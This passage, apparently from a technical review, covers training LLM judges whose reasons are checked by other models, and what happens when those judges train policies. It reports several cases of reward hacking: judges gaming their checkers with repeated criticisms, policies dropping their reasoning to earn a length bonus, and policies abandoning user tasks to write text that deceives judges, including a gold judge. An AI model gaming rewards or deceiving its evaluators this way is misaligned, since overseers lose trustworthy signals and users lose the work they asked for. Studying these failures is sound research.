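| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 39.1 → 42.6 | 48.3 → 52.0 |

The best evidence that DeCert improves judges' reasons is that they agree more with expert points it never used. Sun and colleagues compared the reasons with points that the Qwen team had extracted from HelpSteer3, and agreement rose from 0.206 before training to 0.262 after it. Agreement is still low, and the experts' lists are incomplete, but this result doesn't depend on the checker's assessment of its own work.

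### Can the checker be fooled too?

A checker is also a model, and training rewards the judge for whatever the checker accepts. If the checker has a weakness, the judge can learn to exploit it, just as a policy can exploit a judge. The regress objection is that adding a third model to check the checker would raise the same problem again.

Wang and colleagues saw this happen after long training with their F1-based bonus and MetaRM. The judge began to repeat identical criticisms, and its judgements became very long. Its bonus kept rising while its verdicts got worse. The researchers changed the matching model's instructions so that it first checks for repetition and gives a score of 0 if it finds any. A fix like this only addresses an exploit that someone has already noticed.

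The regress may be manageable. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. A judge looking for errors in a proof has to examine every step, while a meta-verifier checking the claim that line 12 divides by zero can concentrate on that line. If each level of checking is easier than the one below it, a weaker or less thoroughly trained model can still supervise the judge.

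The argument is plausible for mathematics, but Shao and colleagues don't report error rates for the two tasks. Their evidence is indirect: the automatic labelling succeeded, and experts approved the final proofs. The argument also applies only to the errors the judge reports. Checking that a proof has no unreported errors is as hard as judging it from scratch, so the meta-verifier doesn't attempt it.

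Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues also used their 49 hand-labelled critiques to compare two ways of checking. Three models decided whether each critique was correct, first directly and then by comparing its main points with those of a human critique.

| Checker | Right without a human critique | Right with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
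| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Without a human critique, only the strongest model did clearly better than chance. The sample is small, but the gaps between the columns are large. One likely reason is that the checker must decide whether a criticism matters as well as whether it is true, which requires comparing the answers itself, while a human critique already provides most of that comparison.

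Lai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When GPT-OSS-120B judged HelpSteer3 pairs itself, 37.9% of its right verdicts had reasons that didn't match the references. When it was given the references and used as a checker, it agreed fairly well with Gemini 3 Pro, with an F1 score of 0.84. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that accepts everything would score 0.75 if 60% of rationales match their references, assuming that F1 treats a match as the positive result. Gemini itself scored 0.90 when Lai and colleagues compared it with people on 53 rationales from their untrained 14-billion-parameter judge.

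Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a reference isn't always necessary. Their method, DeCert, breaks the problem into small questions, such as whether a quotation supports a claim, and answering these is closer to checking one line of a proof. But a model still has to decide which issues are important, and they acknowledge that the method depends on how reliable and biased its analysing models are.

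The regress also has to end somewhere, and the designs differ in how much human judgement supports the last step.

| Design | What the checker compares the reasons with | Human input about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The proof | Expert grades of the judge's analyses |
| R-Align | Rationales written by Gemini 3 Pro | Reviews of HelpSteer3 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Human critiques or MetaRM's estimate | Critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs |
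| RightDiff | Differences listed by a Qwen model | None required beyond the preference labels |
| DeCert | The answers and a model's list of issues | None |

All five also use a label for the verdict or score, which limits the damage a bad checker can do. Under R-Align or RightDiff, a judge whose reasons pass the check but whose answer is wrong gets no reward. Wang and colleagues tested replacing the label with MetaRM's prediction on pairs without human critiques. The 7-billion-parameter judge improved slightly, from 55.5% to 55.8%, but the Llama judge fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and its score on RewardBench2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. The label protects less when the checker helped produce it, as in DeepSeek's last two rounds.

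A developer who relies on a checker should therefore have people grade some of the judge's rationales at intervals during training. If the checker's grades rise and the human grades don't, the judge is probably exploiting the checker. A second checker model would be cheaper than human graders, but it would miss any weakness both checkers share.

### What checking costs

Checking every sampled judgement makes training slower. Wang and colleagues timed one training step, and the extra time came from comparing judgements with human critiques and from updating and running MetaRM.

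| Judge | Verdict reward | With checking, one task at a time | With checking, tasks overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 156 seconds | 289 seconds | 196 seconds |
| 32B | 655 seconds | 874 seconds | 766 seconds |

With overlapping, the relative increase is smaller for the larger judge, at 17%. Wang and colleagues also pay to use GPT-5 mini as the matching model. Lai and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Pro too expensive to call throughout training, so they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model several times larger than the judges it checked.

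DeCert does this extra computation once, before training, because it scores a fixed collection of about 96,000 judgements. It therefore can't adjust to later changes in the judge's behaviour. DeepSeek's automatic labelling can take 96 model runs for a single label if all sixteen analyses of a proof report an error and each needs five checks.

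## Do these choices matter once the judge trains another model?

A benchmark tests a judge on answers collected in advance. A policy in training keeps generating new answers, and each update makes it more likely to generate the kind that the judge scored highest. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy generates more of that kind, even if the benchmark contains almost no examples.

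### Why a benchmark score can mislead

Two judges can each be right on 95% of a benchmark's pairs and still affect a policy's training differently. Random mistakes slow training without favouring any type of answer. But if nearly all of a judge's mistakes come from overrating answers that claim to have been double-checked, the policy learns to claim checks that it never made.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how quickly a habit like this spreads under GRPO. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the policy's answers have the habit, and they score $g$ standard deviations above the other answers in their group. The log-odds of the habit, $L=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, then change at the rate

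$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2kg\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $k$ is a constant that Reflection's researchers fitted on one training run. Growth is slow while the habit is rare. If $g$ stays the same, a habit that starts in 1% of answers spends 88% of the time it takes to reach 50% just getting to 10%. Developers who look at the policy's answers early in training could easily miss it.

Reflection's researchers use a related equation in which the reward itself rises in proportion to its spread within groups. With the constant fitted once, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

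Accuracy doesn't measure how widely a reward model's scores are spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a policy learns slowly from any reward model that gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. If $V$ is the average variance of those scores at the start of training, the time needed for a fixed gain is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting $V$ to a thousandth of its value therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The paper also proves, in a simplified setting, that a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one, and that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

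Razin and colleagues studied reward models in general, not judges that write reasons. They report that their conclusions hold for practical algorithms, including GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not avoid the problem, because it stretches the judge's noise by the same factor as small differences in score.

### A gold-standard test of reasoning judges

The direct way to evaluate a judge is to train policies with it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026; a different team from DeepSeek-GRM's) did this, using the large open model gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge, whose scores were treated as correct by definition. The gold judge scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores, then used the smaller judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. The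 gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the training judge's scores rise while the gold judge's fall, the policy is exploiting the training judge.

Some of the smaller judges learned by imitation to output a score with no reasoning. The reasoning judges first imitated the gold judge's reasoning and scores, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$r=1-\frac{(s-s^*)^2}{81}$$

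where $s$ is the judge's score and $s^*$ the gold score. An invalid score earned −1. Liu and colleagues found that this reinforcement learning helped mainly by fixing the format. It reduced malformed judgements from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

The shape of the reward may explain why. Suppose a group of eight judgements has two exact scores, three off by one point, two off by two, and one malformed judgement. The malformed judgement gets an advantage of −2.64. The exact scores get +0.41 and the scores off by two get +0.33, so training hardly distinguishes between them. If 5% to 10% of judgements are malformed, between a third and just over half of all groups contain at least one.

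The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The last column describes how the gold judge rated the policies by the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, score only, with criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
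| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

Agreement predicted these outcomes poorly. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point but led to opposite results, and the policies hacked the judge with the highest agreement. Making the score-only judges larger raised the peak and delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty on the policy didn't prevent hacking either, at any of the four weights tested.

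The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse hacking than one that averaged 200. Policies trained with either one generally scored lower with the gold judge than policies trained with the full version, which averaged 982 tokens.

Policies trained with judges that imitate a stronger model's reasoning got high gold scores, but those scores don't reflect better answers. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from a high-scoring Llama policy, and in all of them the policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge into approving it.

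The deception also worked on the gold judge, although its instructions included a warning to look for manipulation. Rewriting those instructions several times didn't help. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena Hard v2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, came within two points of OpenAI's o3 on both creative writing and hard prompts.

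Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. But their inspection suggests a less favourable explanation, in which policies exploited both kinds of judge but only some of the exploits also worked on the gold judge. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may copy its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool the other. Judges trained only on the gold judge's scores would have different weaknesses, and exploiting those wouldn't fool the gold judge. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also has no human ratings, so it can't show how much the answers improved before the policies came to rely on deception.

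### Verdict-only judges as teachers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on short stories and found nearly the opposite ranking. They trained their gold judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. This judge gives a verdict without reasons, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs, on which they trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the verdict-only judges by imitation and the reasoning judges with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

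The reasoning judges could also earn a bonus of 1 for consistency, but it had no effect. A correct verdict received the bonus if most sampled verdicts were correct in both orders of the stories. Within a GRPO group, either every correct verdict received it or none did, so GRPO's rescaling cancelled it. A consistency reward affects training only if it creates differences within a group, as J1's does.

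The judges trained policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and DPO makes the preferred story more likely. If the two verdicts conflict, training skips the pair. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies with Elo, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. But in seven of eight pairings of judge size and policy size, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak Elo. Its average advantage was 126 Elo, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero, accounting only for chance in the comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat might change some of them.

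Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 Elo on average compared with 60 for the others. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the fact that the ratings moved in opposite directions is a sign of reward hacking.

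Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a verdict-only judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter one raised peak Elo from 1,488 to 1,719. The gain was less consistent for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 versus 1,451). In a line fitted to all 16 runs, each doubling of judge size is associated with a gain of 136 Elo for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, while each doubling of policy size is associated with gains of 176 and 119. With so few runs, these estimates may not hold in other experiments.

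A larger policy may also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training. A judge that seems safe in a trial with a small policy could therefore fail early with a large one.

More training on the outcome reward can make a judge more accurate but worse for training another model. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one reasoning judge during its training. It matched 79.2% of the gold labels after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier copy trained a better policy. The comparison is informative because both copies had the same starting model, reward and format, but it is only one comparison, and the difference could be due to chance.

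One possible reason is that mistakes have unequal effects. Let $\Delta$ measure how much more strongly the policy favours the better story than its starting model does. In DPO, reversing the judge's verdict changes the gradient of the loss by

$$\beta\nabla\Delta$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's restraint on the policy and $\nabla\Delta$ is the direction and size of the change in weights that would raise $\Delta$. A mistake on a pair with a large gradient therefore does more damage than one on a pair with a small gradient, but accuracy counts them equally. The researchers didn't have the data to check whether this caused the gap.

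### Does the gold judge favour its own kind?

The two studies reach different conclusions about reasoning, but they also used different gold judges. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasons, and the judges that imitated its reasoning produced the policies it scored highest. Raychev and colleagues used one trained by imitation to give only a verdict, and judges trained the same way usually won. In both cases, a judge may have done well partly because it shared the gold judge's preferences, a possibility Raychev and colleagues raise. They also note that their comparison changes both the training method and the format, so it can't isolate the effect of writing reasons.

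A larger Qwen3 model, used as another judge, showed little preference for either format. It compared 80 pairs of stories from policies at their peak gold ratings and chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of them. Gold ratings were also high despite a loss of variety. In one of the two settings examined, 94% of the verdict-only policy's stories began with the same line.

The two studies' results are more similar for judges trained only by reinforcement learning on outcomes. In both, these judges were accurate on fixed answers but tended to train other models less well than their accuracy suggested.

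Both studies also give reasons to doubt that keeping a policy close to its starting point solves the problem. In the first, KL penalties didn't prevent hacking. In the second, a strong restraint limited improvement as measured by the gold judge. Weakening DPO's restraint from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

### How Beam's recipe changed after it collapsed

Developers of real models don't have a gold judge, so Reflection relied on repeated human ratings instead. Its judge compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed anchor answer from another model and rates it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. The two answers appear in the same order for every sample from a prompt, so any position bias affects the whole GRPO group in roughly the same way and largely cancels out.

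After the policy learned to exploit the judge in the first version of the recipe, Reflection switched to stronger judges and anchors. Anchor strength matters because a policy that already beats every anchor gets nearly the same reward for all its answers, which leaves it little to learn from. Ratings levelled off early with the second version but kept rising throughout training with the third, which added fixes for particular exploits.

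One exploit was asking needless follow-up questions, a habit the policy had picked up from other training tasks, such as customer service, where it did need more information from the user. Reflection added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalized unnecessary content, including follow-up questions and self-praise, and the other penalized withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection set each penalty's weight by how often it agreed with human labels, and multiplied the judge's reward by the results. It also subtracted a penalty for length, because the judge preferred longer answers.

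Every two weeks, people rated how the latest versions of the policy answered 200 to 300 prompts. Their priorities changed as the policy improved. At first they cared most about coverage of the question, but later they cared less about coverage and more about focus. A judge calibrated only at the start would have kept pushing the policy towards coverage even after people valued it less.

Reflection's evaluation judge predicted that the finished model would beat GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. Together, these results are stronger evidence of a real gain than the judge's score alone. They don't show which change prevented another collapse, because Reflection made several between versions.

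### How a bonus removed the policy's reasoning

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure at Gnani.AI, an Indian company that builds models for English and Indian languages. The company used a 26-billion-parameter judge only in an unreleased experiment. The judge scores two answers and then ranks them. Its reward was +4 for a correct ranking, minus deductions for scores and rankings far from the labels. It lost another 0.5 if its scores contradicted its ranking, and it received −8 for an unreadable verdict.

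In 78% of groups, every sampled judgement chose the same answer, so the judgements differed only in the small errors in the scores and the strength of the ranking. The team subtracted only the mean; dividing by the standard deviation would have inflated these differences. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters.

The policy reasoned before answering, but the judge saw only the answer. When the length of the reasoning began to drift, the team added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Average reasoning length then fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. The policy could always earn the bonus by shortening its reasoning, and the judge evidently didn't penalize the answers enough to prevent this.

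The team then tried penalizing reasoning that was either shorter or longer than a target length. This still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The final design penalizes length only above a generous limit.

Training with the judge raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the policy lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that require an exact phrase from a passage. It still found the phrase about as often as before, but now put the phrase inside a sentence. When a translation task required English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

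Raj and colleagues recovered 81% of the losses by training the policy to match the word probabilities of its earlier version. This also reduced some of the gains, including those in programming and mathematics.

### Which failures come from the judge's own reward?

These failures can be separated by whether a perfect judge would have prevented them. Even with perfect scores for its visible answers, Raj and colleagues' policy would have stopped reasoning on prompts that it could answer equally well without reasoning, because the bonus would still have favoured skipping it. That failure came from how the developers combined the judge's score with another reward, and changing the shape of the length term fixed it without changing the judge.

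The same team had a similar problem when it mixed prompts scored by the judge with mathematics and multiple-choice questions that a program could check. It planned for the judge to score 70% of the prompts. The judge's forced rankings always produced different scores within a group, but 35% to 49% of the groups with checkable answers were entirely correct or entirely wrong, and training discarded them. This raised the judge's share of the remaining groups to about 80%, and a more accurate judge wouldn't have prevented it.

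The judge was at fault in Liu and colleagues' study, because a perfect judge would not have approved the deceptive answers. That doesn't mean the reward used to train the judge caused the fault. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges with and without imitation were trained on the same reward but led to different outcomes, so comparing them shows the effect of the imitation stage. Both kinds of judge could be exploited.

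The cause of Beam's preference for long answers is harder to identify. It could have come from the human labels, the judge's starting model, or the way Reflection trained the judge. The length penalty compensates for the preference whatever its cause, so the penalty's success doesn't show which it was. The cause of the wrapped answers in Gnani.AI's experiment is also unclear. The judge may have learned to overrate full sentences, or the developers may have relied on a judge of open-ended helpfulness without rewarding short answers where a task required them.

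Two experiments come closer to isolating the judge's reward. The Qwen team changed only that reward, by adding credit for sound reasons, and the resulting policy wrote better on Arena Hard v2. Raychev and colleagues compared saved copies of the judge that differed only in how long they had trained. Neither experiment varied how the scores were used, and both evaluated the policy with another model. None of these projects trained judges with different rewards and used each with and without a length penalty, so they can't show whether a better reward for the judge would make such corrections unnecessary.
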